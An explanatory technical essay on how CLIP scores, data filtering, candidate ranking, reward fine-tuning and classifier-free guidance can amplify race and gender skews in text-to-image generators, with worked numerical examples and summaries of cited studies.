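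Texts can become hubs too. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, and some developers try to improve the model by moving the regions closer together. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found that moving them too far made CLIP assign many pictures to a few class names. The position of a class name's vector relative to the gap between the regions predicted how many pictures CLIP assigned to it, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 across ten datasets.

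*Query-bank normalization* reduces the advantage of hubs without retraining the model. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, first collect a bank of sample texts and score every image against each of them. When a new text q arrives, one version of the method replaces the cosine between q and image x with

exp(β cos(q, x)) / Σ_b exp(β cos(b, x))

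The sum runs over the texts b in the bank, and β controls how much small differences count. Suppose a hub scores 0.30 with the new text and 0.28 with every text in the bank, while another image scores 0.29 and 0.15. Plain cosine similarity ranks the hub first. With β = 20, the other image's corrected score is about 11 times the hub's. A badly chosen bank can make the results worse than no correction, so Bogolin and colleagues also propose applying the correction only if the top-ranked image is one that the bank's texts tend to retrieve.

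Wang and colleagues measured the effect on COCO and added a second bank, made of images. They report the skewness of the retrieval counts, which is 0 if the counts are symmetric around their average and grows as a few images account for more of the retrievals.

| Correction to CLIP's scores | Skewness | Searches that put the right image first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 30.3% |
| Bank of texts | 0.90 | 35.2% |
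| Banks of texts and images | 0.42 | 37.9% |

On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the same correction methods changed Wang and colleagues' results by about a point at most. Chowdhury and colleagues, however, gained 6.4 points on Flickr30k with the two-bank method, which they tuned on separate data.

This correction would not improve the ideal score. Averaged over all training captions, exp s(x, y) comes to Σ p(y) × p(x, y) / [p(x)p(y)], which equals 1 for every image, ignoring the constant. With a large bank of such captions and β set to CLIP's scale factor, the denominator would be the same for every image, so the ranking would not change. The gains on COCO suggest that real scores contain a part that depends on the image alone. Some of that part may arise because COCO's plain descriptions differ from the web text on which CLIP was trained.

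None of these studies checks whether hubs are popular images, which would require counting similar pictures in the training data. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) provides the closest evidence on what hubs look like. It ranks images by the average similarity of their vectors to those of other images. High-ranking images tend to be simple sketches or photographs with large plain backgrounds, while low-ranking ones often contain text or a jumble of distinctive objects. If hubs follow the same pattern, they are generic but not necessarily common in the training data.

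Some evidence on gender comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who searched photographs of 23 occupations, half showing men and half showing women, with captions such as "the supervisor and their computer". Men's share of the top six results was 35 points higher than women's, at about 67% to 33%. The team then corrected each image's score by subtracting a fraction of its average score with the 16 closest captions in a reference set. The gap fell to 7 points, and the share of top results that showed the right occupation rose from 56.5% to 69.6%.

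So part of CLIP's preference for men in these searches came from some images scoring too high across texts, which fits its lean toward men on evenly split words. But each image's correction depends on its closest captions, so the correction may also have removed advantages specific to one occupation. Stereotypes in opposite directions can also average out to a gap near zero.

### Through the text encoder into the generator

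A generator can pick up CLIP's associations without using CLIP scores. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and similar models, the CLIP text encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while the generator learns which pictures go with which of the encoder's vectors. Suppose the generator has seen many captions about women and almost none about perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines during surgery. If CLIP's vectors for "perfusionist" resemble those for "nurse" and "woman", the generator will tend to draw a woman, even though its own training pictures don't link perfusionists with women.

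For a common word such as "nurse", the generator has thousands of training images and can correct the associations it gets from the encoder. The encoder's influence should therefore be strongest for rare words. It may also be weaker than we would expect from CLIP's scores, because contrastive training shapes a single vector for the whole text, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each piece of the prompt.

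Published measurements, several of them summarized by Girrbach and colleagues, show that generators built on CLIP share its associations. When Wolfe and Caliskan asked a CLIP-based image generator to turn portraits into "an American person", it lightened the skin of people of every race. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) compared 43 CLIP models with people's first impressions of faces, including impressions of traits that aren't visible, such as trustworthiness. Models trained on more data reproduced the subtler impressions more closely, and Stable Diffusion showed the same biases.

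These results don't show whether the generator got its associations from CLIP or learned them directly from similar web images. The LAION-400M regression doesn't show this either. Women's share of the images for a word predicts bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion about equally well, which we would expect if both learned from similar web data, whether or not Stable Diffusion also inherited bias from CLIP's encoder. LAION's counts are also only a proxy for CLIP's training data, because OpenAI trained the encoder on its own dataset.

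To isolate the text encoder's effect, a developer would have to train the same generator twice on the same pictures, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with another, and compare the people each version depicts for the same prompts. It would be better to use two CLIP encoders, one of them trained on rebalanced data, because a different kind of encoder also changes how well the generator follows the prompt.

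## Ranking, filtering and optimizing images by score

CLIP's associations can affect which images people see even if the generator doesn't share them. Developers use CLIP's scores to filter training pairs, pick the highest-scoring of several generated images, and fine-tune generators to produce high-scoring ones.

### How selection changes a share

Suppose 70% of the candidate images for a prompt are stereotype-consistent. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0.5 for the stereotype-consistent images and 0 for the others. A random stereotype-consistent image then outscores a random other image only 64% of the time.

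When 70% of generated images are stereotype-consistent, best-of-2 selection raises that share to about 76% among the selected images. Both candidates are stereotype-consistent 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the selected image is too. Another 42% of pairs are mixed, and the stereotype-consistent image is selected in 64% of those.

Keeping only the pictures that score above 0.5 has a similar effect. Half of the stereotype-consistent pictures pass, compared with 31% of the others, so the stereotype-consistent share rises from 70% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.093), or 79%.

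| Selection rule | Pictures kept | Stereotype-consistent share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% |
| Best of 2 | 50% | 76% |
| Best of 4 | 25% | 80% |
| Score above 0.5 | 44% | 79% |
| Score above 1.5 | 13% | 85% |
| Score above 2.5 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Best of 512 | 0.2% | 92% |

Stricter selection raises the share of stereotype-consistent pictures because the odds that a picture is stereotype-consistent increase with its score. At score x, those odds are (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.5x − 0.125), or about 2 to 1 at a score of 0 and 9 to 1 at a score of 3.

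Suppose 70% of the generated images are stereotype-consistent. If their scores have the same distribution as those of the other images, their share stays at 70% no matter how strict the selection is. Equal averages are not enough if the spreads differ. For example, suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 0, but the stereotype-consistent images look more alike, so their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. Keeping only images that score above 1.5 would then lower their share from 70% to just over half.

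### Filtering the training data

The public datasets LAION and DataComp both keep only image-text pairs that score above a CLIP cut-off. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds. LAION-400M kept pairs with a CLIP cosine above 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B used 0.28. DataComp, a benchmark for ways of filtering web data, kept the top 30% of its pool, a cut-off of 0.243 with one CLIP model and 0.281 with another. LAION-5B started from about 50 billion pairs, so its filter kept roughly one in ten. The curators chose their thresholds to improve results on tasks such as image classification.

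Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million image-text pairs. In a sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face-analysis service found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterward, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%.

The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for men. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the gap in scores is about 0.12 standard deviations, a quarter of the gap in the worked example. A filter as strict as LAION-5B's would raise men's share to about 64% if the gap were the same. A second labeling method, which compared each face's CLIP vector with those of people who had reported their own gender, gave slightly closer pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

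The studies of LAION's training images lacked this before-and-after comparison, but it measures men's share of all faces, not their share in each occupation. The closest evidence on stereotypes comes from captions. For common words, Hong and colleagues compared how often captions containing the word passed the filter when they also mentioned a man or a woman. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women. Some of these differences have little to do with stereotypes, since the word "queen" already refers to a woman.

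The filter did not always favor the majority. White faces made up about two thirds of the sample by the CLIP-based labels, but the filter passed Black faces most often, at 35% for men and 29% for women, and Asian faces least often. An ideal score could produce such results, since it is higher for distinctive matches than for common ones.

The patterns for language and age were closer to popularity bias. English was the most common language (35.5% of captions) and had the highest pass rate (48%), as we would expect from a model trained on English. Girls outnumbered boys among the youngest faces and passed more often, while men outnumbered women and passed more often among adults over 20. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity words.

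Hong and colleagues caution that these differences may arise because some groups appear more often on websites with better captions, rather than because of how CLIP scores the people themselves. Images from stock photo sites and from American and British news sites passed the filter at much higher rates than average, and the audit could not separate the effect of the site from the effect of the person.

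### The DALL-E 2 content filter

Filters that ignore how well an image matches its text can also shift the mix of people in generated images. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data with classifiers that used only the images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a test in which one copy of an earlier generator, GLIDE, was trained on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

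The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased.

Overall, the filter lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 8.5%, which is too little to explain the change in the CEO pictures by itself. If women had been in 15% of the CEO pictures and the filter had removed them at these average rates, their share would have fallen only to about 14%. The filter probably removed pictures of female executives at a higher rate, or the generator exaggerated the change. OpenAI gave no counts of the CEO images, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

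OpenAI offset the filter by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A small classifier, built on CLIP's image vectors, estimated whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data. An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, and so a 20% probability of coming from the filtered data, counted four times. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. After further training with the weights, the filtered model's output was much closer to the unfiltered model's. The method restores the mix from before filtering, including any skew the web data already had.

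For its next generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Early versions of DALL-E 3 tended to show people who were white, young and female, so the final system's skew differed from the one in the CEO test.

### Choosing among finished pictures

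OpenAI's first DALL-E relied heavily on best-of-N selection. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues generated 512 candidates for each caption and ranked them with CLIP (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). The examples on the project's web page were the top 32 of 512 (OpenAI, *DALL·E*). In the worked example, the best of 512 would be stereotype-consistent 92% of the time, as would 87% of the top 32.

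In the DALL-E paper's main result, human judges found the model's pictures more realistic than an earlier model's 90% of the time. CLIP had chosen the pictures they saw, so the result reflects both the generator and the ranking. On its DALL-E page, OpenAI named bias in the outputs as a subject for future study.

Researchers still select images with CLIP, although they now use other scores too. *EPIC* (2026) lists CLIP-like similarity among the common selection scores, along with models that answer questions about an image and vision-language models used as judges. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) uses the cosine between CLIP's image and prompt vectors as its reward, and its search raised that reward by 20% over ordinary sampling. *Distribution-Calibrated Candidate Selection for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) selects among four images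 of a particular subject using CLIP and DINOv2 features. It also penalizes images that resemble those already chosen for other prompts, which should limit homogenization.

Some methods rank images with a model other than CLIP. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) ranks three to nine candidate images by VQAScore, the probability that a question-answering model outputs "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the text describes. *ImageDoctor* (2025) generates 16 images per prompt with Flux-dev and uses a learned scoring model to choose among them. These are research methods, so they don't show how many commercial services rank their images before users see them.

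CLIP scores are unreliable for some kinds of prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tests scorers by giving them one image with a correct and an incorrect description. On two tests of spatial relations, CLIP scored the correct description higher 53.5% and 48.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a scorer can't detect whether a cup is to the left of a plate, its ranking of the candidate images depends on their other differences, which may include the appearance of the person holding the cup.

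### Scores for matched pictures

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, to measure how much these affect the score. They tested CLIP, VQAScore and three models trained on human preferences (PickScore, ImageReward and HPS). One set contains only faces, and the other two show people at work and in other settings. The prompts name occupations or traits but not race or gender, as in "a photo of a nurse".

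For each scorer, picture set and prompt, the researchers put the scores on a common scale and fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

β₂ captures the difference between women's and men's scores. If the scorers measured only image quality and the match to the prompt, β₂ should be close to zero.

Scores often differed between men's and women's faces, especially for jobs. On average across the scorers, occupations accounted for 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. The gaps also correlated with US labor statistics, with men's faces tending to score higher for jobs held mostly by men and women's faces for jobs held mostly by women. Differences were smaller in one of the sets that show people at work, where uniforms and surroundings also indicate the job. The ideal score would show the same pattern.

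The results for race depend on the scorer. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a dishonest person". VQAScore ranked white people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last, although Black faces passed DataComp's CLIP filter most often. The two findings are compatible because the filter compares each photograph with its own caption, while Abdel Magid and colleagues scored every image in a set against the same prompt.

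In many majority-female jobs, men's faces scored higher than women's. The reverse did not happen in majority-male jobs.

### What men's advantage implies for the ideal score

The ideal score for a job is higher for women's faces than for men's if women make up a larger share of that job's pictures than of all pictures of people. Women made up less than half of all pictures of people in the LAION-400M counts of Girrbach and colleagues, so in such data women's faces should score higher for any job whose pictures show mostly women.

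A popularity term doesn't explain the result either. If the score included popularity in full, it would rank images by how common they are among the job's pictures, so images of women would still rank higher in jobs where women were the majority. Images of men could rank higher in those jobs only if the score counted men's overall frequency more than once.

One possible explanation is that web pictures differ from the workforce. For example, women could hold 60% of the positions in a job but appear in only 40% of its pictures. Another explanation is that captions may mention a woman's gender more often than a man's even in these jobs, as LAION's captions of mechanics do, so that a caption without a gender word favors men. Either could make a score favor men even if it follows pointwise mutual information exactly.

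A third explanation is that part of the score depends only on the image and favors pictures of men. That would depart from the ideal, and it fits the earlier finding that correcting for such an advantage removed most of men's lead in CLIP searches.

Comparing the gaps with women's share of the web pictures for each job, rather than their share of the workforce, could distinguish between these explanations. Abdel Magid and colleagues also describe the asymmetry for the scorers as a group, so it is weak evidence about contrastive training in particular.

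Ranking images by these scores would likely increase the share of men among those selected for majority-male jobs, and often for majority-female jobs too. Audits of finished images found the same default toward men.

### Optimizing the starting noise

A developer can search for noise that produces a high-scoring image instead of choosing among random images. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this with three generators that turn noise into an image in one step. They calculated how small changes to the noise would affect the score, adjusted the noise to raise the score, and repeated this 100 times without changing the generators' weights.

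The researchers wanted to know whether this changes the people in the pictures, and needed a varied starting set to find out. The generators rarely produced one from neutral prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". A CLIP model guided the search toward reference pictures of such people. The search gave 1,800 starting pictures across 15 occupations, of which 1,114 were classified as white, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino.

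Abdel Magid and colleagues then optimized the noise for each score and compared the people shown in the images before and after. As a control, they used a reward that depends only on the amount of fine detail in the image and involves no training data. The table averages the results for Asian, Black and Latino people, using the counts they give for each group.

| Reward | Non-white to white | Women to men | Men to women |
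|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 16% | 13% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 39% | 10% |
| CLIP | 36% | 26% | 13% |
| PickScore | 21% | 11% | 12% |
| LAION's aesthetic score | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| Fine-detail control | 20% | 9% | 3% |

The 36% for CLIP overstates its effect because the control changed about 20% by the same average, a difference of 17 points. Weighting every picture equally, rather than every group, gives 35% for CLIP and 14% for the control, a difference of 21 points. CLIP turned 33% of the Black people and 40% of the Asian people in the pictures white, compared with 10% and 15% for the control. The rates for Latino people were almost the same, at 28 of 78 for CLIP and 26 of 78 for the control.

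Optimizing for CLIP also turned 13% of the white people in the pictures non-white, so the white share of all 1,800 pictures rose only from 62% to 67%. With the control, it fell to 61%. These results depend on the starting mix. If the four groups had been equally large, the same rates of change would have raised the white share from 25% to 49% with CLIP and to 37% with the control.

The changes in the control are probably due partly to the starting pictures. The search had pushed the generators toward people they rarely draw for these prompts, so a small disturbance could return the generators to their usual output. CLIP optimization may also disturb the pictures more than the control does, in which case the difference between the two is not entirely due to a preference for white people. But when the researchers reversed the optimization to lower the CLIP score, only 14% of non-white people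 became white, so the effect depends on the direction of the optimization and not just on how much it disturbs the pictures.

The labels are a more serious problem because they come from CLIP. As in Bianchi and colleagues' audit, the classifier gives each picture the label of the group whose average CLIP vector is nearest. Optimizing for CLIP's score directly moves the picture's vector, so its label could change even if the person looks much the same. The paper shows examples in which the person visibly changes, but it doesn't report how often people would agree with the labels. Having people label the pictures before and after optimization would show how much of the 17 to 21 points reflects visible changes in the people pictured.

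The gender results show the same default toward men. CLIP turned 26% of women into men and 13% of men into women, compared with 9% and 3% for the control. Women's share of the pictures fell from 48.5% to about 43% with CLIP and to about 46% with the control.

Optimizing for PickScore changed the depicted person's race about as often as the control did. But in a separate test with prompts such as "full body photo of a female riding a bike", it raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Measuring only race and gender would not detect this change.

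### Fine-tuning on a reward

Fine-tuning builds the selection into the generator's weights. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the output has moved from that of the original model. If training reaches the optimum, each image's probability is its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

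In the worked example, this multiplies the odds of a stereotype-consistent picture by exp(0.5/β), with β measured in standard deviations of the score. Their share rises from 70% to 79% at β = 1, to 86% at β = 0.5 and to 95% at β = 0.25. The pictures within each group also become more alike, because the highest-scoring ones become more common. If β were close to zero, the generator would produce only its highest-scoring picture.

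Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tested the effect on video generators. They first measured each reward model's own preference by generating pictures of men and women of seven ethnic groups doing 42 things, such as baking or fishing, and scoring them against prompts that didn't mention gender. Then they fine-tuned the same video generator with each reward model and counted the men and women in its videos, using three vision-language models to label them. The labels correlated strongly with human ones for gender (0.89) and less strongly for ethnicity (0.73).

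The table converts their gender score into percentages. A positive preference means that the reward model scored men higher.

| Reward model | Preference for men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

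The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the reward model causes the shift. Cai and colleagues built two preference datasets from the same pairs of pictures. One always marked the man as better, and the other always marked the woman as better. They trained a reward model on each dataset, and fine-tuning the generator with these models moved it in opposite directions.

The size of a reward model's preference did not predict how far the generator's output shifted. HPSv2.1, which preferred women by only 0.10, reduced men's share more than the model that preferred women by 0.74. By the arithmetic above, a gap of 0.10 would reduce men's share from 90% to 61% only under extremely strict selection. The reward models' preferences may differ between the test pictures and the video frames, and fine-tuning can do more to a generator than reweight its existing output.

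HPS and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but CLIP itself slightly preferred women in this test, by 0.07 standard deviations. Other tests found that CLIP leans toward men, but they used occupations and faces rather than activities and generated pictures, so CLIP's preference may vary with the prompt. HPSv2.0's strong preference for men was absent from CLIP, so it must have come from fine-tuning on human choices.

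The results for ethnic variety are less clear. Cai and colleagues measure it as the probability that two randomly chosen videos show people of different ethnic groups. It was 0.14 before fine-tuning, 0.13 after HPSv2.0, 0.10 after HPSv2.1 and 0.15 after PickScore. It also fell in two published generators whose developers had fine-tuned them with reward models, from 0.05 to 0.03 in one and from 0.13 to 0.11 in the other. Variety was low in all these generators even before fine-tuning, so it had little room to fall. A second measure, each group's share minus one seventh, should never be below −0.14, but the paper reports values as low as −0.43, so its figures for individual ethnic groups are unreliable.

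There is less evidence on how reward fine-tuning affects demographic variety in image generators. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized the noise and did not test fine-tuning because it takes a lot of computation. They cite earlier work in which over-optimizing a reward made a generator produce nearly the same image from different starting noise. Ban and colleagues' fine-tuning narrowed the style of FLUX.2's pictures, but they did not measure demographic variety. A direct test would be to fine-tune an image generator on a CLIP score and, separately, on a control reward, and have people label its images from before and after.

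## Guidance during generation

Guidance changes an image while it is being generated, whereas filters, rankings and rewards act on training data, finished images or the generator's weights. At each step from noise to image, the *sampler*, the program that runs the steps, adjusts the step's direction so that the result fits the prompt better. Developers have done this with separate scoring models such as CLIP, but now mostly use the generator's own predictions. In theory, both methods strengthen whatever features the prompt makes more common than usual, even if only a minority of the prompt's images have them.

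### Steering with CLIP and without it

A diffusion model learns which small change would make a noisy picture more probable. If pₜ(x) is the probability of picture x at noise level t, that change is the gradient ∇ log pₜ(x), the direction in which log pₜ rises fastest. Bayes' rule splits the direction for a prompt c into two parts:

∇ log pₜ(x|c) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(c|x)

The first part makes the picture more plausible regardless of its caption, and the second makes it more likely to have the caption c. In *classifier guidance*, the first part comes from a generator that doesn't use prompts, and the second comes from a separate model that predicts the caption from the picture. The developer multiplies the second part by a guidance scale γ to increase the prompt's influence.

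CLIP guidance uses CLIP as the separate model. The ideal similarity score is log [p(c|x) / p(c)] plus a constant, and p(c) is the same for every picture x, so the gradient of the score equals the gradient of log p(c|x). At each step the sampler moves the picture in the direction that raises the score, without any retraining of the generator. Other scores can replace CLIP's, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a family of methods that steer generation by the gradient of an external objective.

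The main difficulty is that unfinished pictures are full of noise. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that classifier guidance uses a second model trained to recognize noisy pictures. CLIP learned from ordinary web pictures, so its scores for unfinished ones are less reliable. A developer has to train a version of CLIP on noisy pictures or apply CLIP to a guess at the finished picture. Either way, the sampler must run a second network at every step. The sampler can also find changes that raise the score without making the picture fit the prompt better to a human eye.

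*Classifier-free guidance* avoids the second network. During training, developers drop the prompt from a random share of the examples, so that one generator learns to make predictions both with a prompt and without it (*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) sets out the procedure). During generation, the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates:

guided prediction = unprompted + γ × (prompted − unprompted)

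If the model predicts 0.20 for one value in the picture without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the guided value is 0.24 at a guidance scale of γ = 1 and 0.50 at γ = 7.5.

This works as a substitute because, by Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions corresponds to ∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜ(c|x). The generator therefore contains an implicit classifier trained at every noise level.

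*Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) lists as an advantage of classifier-free guidance that it requires only one trained model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that, in practice, classifier guidance worked best as an extra push to a generator that already took the prompt into account, which made a separate classifier partly redundant. CLIP's associations can still influence a picture made with classifier-free guidance, but only through the text encoder or the training data.

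### The shared target

With either method, the sampler follows the direction

∇ log pₜ(x) + γ ∇ log pₜ(c|x)

This is the gradient of log [pₜ(x) × pₜ(c|x)^γ]. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), so for finished pictures the target is proportional to

p(x) × [p(x|c) / p(x)]^γ = p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ)

Guidance at scale γ targets p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(γ−1). At γ = 1 this is p(x|c), the distribution the generator learned for the prompt. Each extra unit of γ multiplies a picture's probability by p(x|c)/p(x), the ratio whose logarithm is the picture's pointwise mutual information with the prompt. Fine-tuning a generator on an ideal CLIP score would have the same optimum if the penalty for moving away from its original output had weight β = 1/(γ − 1).

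CLIP guidance has this target only if CLIP's score is ideal. The value of γ also depends on CLIP's scale factor. If the factor is 100, adding the gradient of the raw cosine similarity with a weight of 300 gives γ = 3 for a generator that ignores the prompt, or γ = 4 if the generator already uses the prompt.

### What the target does to shares

Suppose, to begin with, that the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is the same for all pictures that share an attribute a, such as showing a woman. Adding up the target over the pictures with the attribute, and over those without it, gives a rule for the log-odds (the *logit*, which is the logarithm of a share divided by one minus that share):

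logit of the guided share = γ × logit p(a|c) − (γ − 1) × logit p(a)

Here p(a|c) is the attribute's share among the pictures the generator draws for the prompt without extra guidance, and p(a) is its share among the pictures it draws with no prompt. In the invented nurse example from the discussion of the ideal score, women are 80% of nurses and 50% of people in general. In the invented chess example, men are 60% of chess players and 70% of people in general.

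| Guidance scale γ | Women among nurses | Men among chess players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 94% | 49% |
| 3 | 98% | 38% |
| 7.5 | over 99.9% | 8% |

At γ = 2, guidance raises the odds of a woman among the nurses from 4:1 to 16:1. It also squares the odds of a man among the chess players, from 1.5 to 2.25, but then divides them by the odds without a prompt, 2.33, which leaves slightly less than even odds. Men are the majority of chess players, but guidance reduces their share because a man is less likely with the chess player prompt than with no prompt. An attribute keeps its share at every scale only if it is as common with the prompt as without it.

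The rule overstates the effect of guidance when other features of the picture already identify the job. If every nurse wears a badge that is enough to determine the caption, as in the earlier example, the ratio is the same for women and men, and women stay at 80% at any guidance scale.

The earlier example of hospital scrubs falls in between. Web authors write "nurse" for 60% of the women in scrubs and 30% of the men. If the generator's nurses all wear scrubs, each unit increase in γ doubles the odds that a nurse is a woman instead of quadrupling them, and women's share rises from 80% to 89% at γ = 2 and 94% at γ = 3.

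*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for how guidance changes the odds between two groups. The guidance term is raised to the power of the scale and averaged within each group, and the odds are multiplied by the ratio of the two averages. If the term has the same distribution in both groups, the target distribution keeps their shares unchanged at every scale. Equal averages at one scale do not guarantee this, because a high scale gives most of the weight to the few best-fitting pictures, and a group whose pictures vary more in fit will have more of those.

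### Why samplers miss the target

Guided samplers do not draw from p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ), although many explanations of guidance assume that they do. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove this with simple counterexamples in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. To reach a given distribution, a sampler needs the direction for a noisy version of that distribution at each noise level. Guidance instead combines the directions for the noisy versions of p(x|c) and p(x). The result differs because adding noise and then raising to a power is not the same as raising to a power and then adding noise. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) also rejects the idea that guidance samples from a sharpened distribution.

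In their first counterexample, a "picture" is a single number. All pictures together follow a bell curve with variance 2, and those for the prompt follow one with variance 1 and the same center. Bradley and Nakkiran solve this case exactly for two common samplers. DDIM follows a fixed path from the starting noise, while DDPM adds fresh random noise along the way. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution. Their formulas give these variances with guidance:

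| γ | Target | DDPM (fresh noise) | DDIM (fixed path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Both samplers lose more variety than the target requires, and at γ = 7.5 DDIM loses nearly all of it. Two services that run the same generator at the same guidance scale but use different samplers could therefore differ in how varied their pictures are.

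The second counterexample has two clusters of pictures, far apart, and a prompt that describes one of them. The clusters barely overlap in finished pictures, so the target is almost the same as the unguided distribution. The samplers still produced a shifted distribution, because the clusters overlap when there is enough noise, and guidance then acts to separate them. The nurses with badges may be a similar case. A badge isn't visible in an early, blurred picture, so guidance at that point may respond to the general association between nurses and women, even though the badge would make that association irrelevant in the finished picture. If so, a sampler could amplify a stereotype that the target does not amplify.

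Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided DDPM step amounts to an ordinary denoising step for the prompt, followed by a small random correction toward a sharper distribution. That distribution has the same form as the target, but with 2γ − 1 in place of γ, so a guidance scale of 7.5 means corrections toward a scale of 14. Each noise level gets only one small correction, so the images need not follow that sharper distribution.

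For samplers that follow a fixed path, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact result. It is the target multiplied by

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) × D)

D adds up the squared difference between the prompted and unprompted directions along the path that leads to the picture, with a weight for each noise level. Pictures become rarer if these directions differ a lot along their paths. In the bell-curve example, the directions differ most far from the center, which explains the extra narrowing. Samples from a toy model closely matched the formula, but evaluating it for "women among nurses" requires following the paths of a real generator.

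A third analysis, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), covers prompts whose pictures come in several types. It treats the prompted pictures as several clusters and the unprompted ones as a single cluster centered among them, on the grounds that generators produce poor pictures without a prompt. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster and concentrates the output around one prototype, the picture the sampler would make if the starting noise were zero everywhere. The concentration has a limit, so some variety remains even at very high guidance scales.

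Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on the Klein version of FLUX.2 with prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two types at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colors. As γ rose, the prototype's type took a growing share of the 512 pictures at each scale, but the other type did not vanish. The log-odds rule would predict no change for an even split if the general rate is also even, as it plausibly is for left and right. Guidance may therefore favor a type just because it lies near the center of the prompt's pictures, which is closer to popularity bias than anything the rule describes. The evidence is limited because they did not measure the general rates. They also assume that the unprompted pictures vary no more than a single cluster does, which they call unrealistic.

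Not every analysis predicts a large distortion. Pavasovic and colleagues, cited by both Pfrommer and colleagues and Jiang and Ma, studied two clusters in a high-dimensional space. Guidance makes the average overshoot and the spread shrink, but both errors disappear as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Real pictures have many dimensions, but measurements are needed to tell whether they have enough for this result to apply.

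### Below and above the training level

Amplification by guidance is easiest to measure when the training data have a planted skew. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on such data and changed only the sampler's settings. In Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own background color, which appears in a chosen percentage of its pictures. In BFFHQ, a set of faces, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They counted how often the generated pictures followed the planted pattern. No caption is ambiguous, so this method avoids the difficulty of choosing comparable training images, which complicated the audits of Stable Diffusion.

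The share of generated images that followed the pattern rose with guidance on both datasets. This share was below the training level at low guidance and with fewer steps, and above it at high guidance. On the two-digit version of Biased MNIST, where 99% of the training images had the matching color, each point on the curve came from 4,000 images.

Roos and colleagues give the planted share in BFFHQ as 95% in their description of the dataset but as 99.5% beside the guidance results. A generator whose faces followed the pattern 97% of the time would amplify the skew if the share were 95% and reduce it if the share were 99.5%. The upward trend holds either way, but the guidance scale at which amplification starts depends on which figure is correct. The Biased MNIST result does not have this problem.

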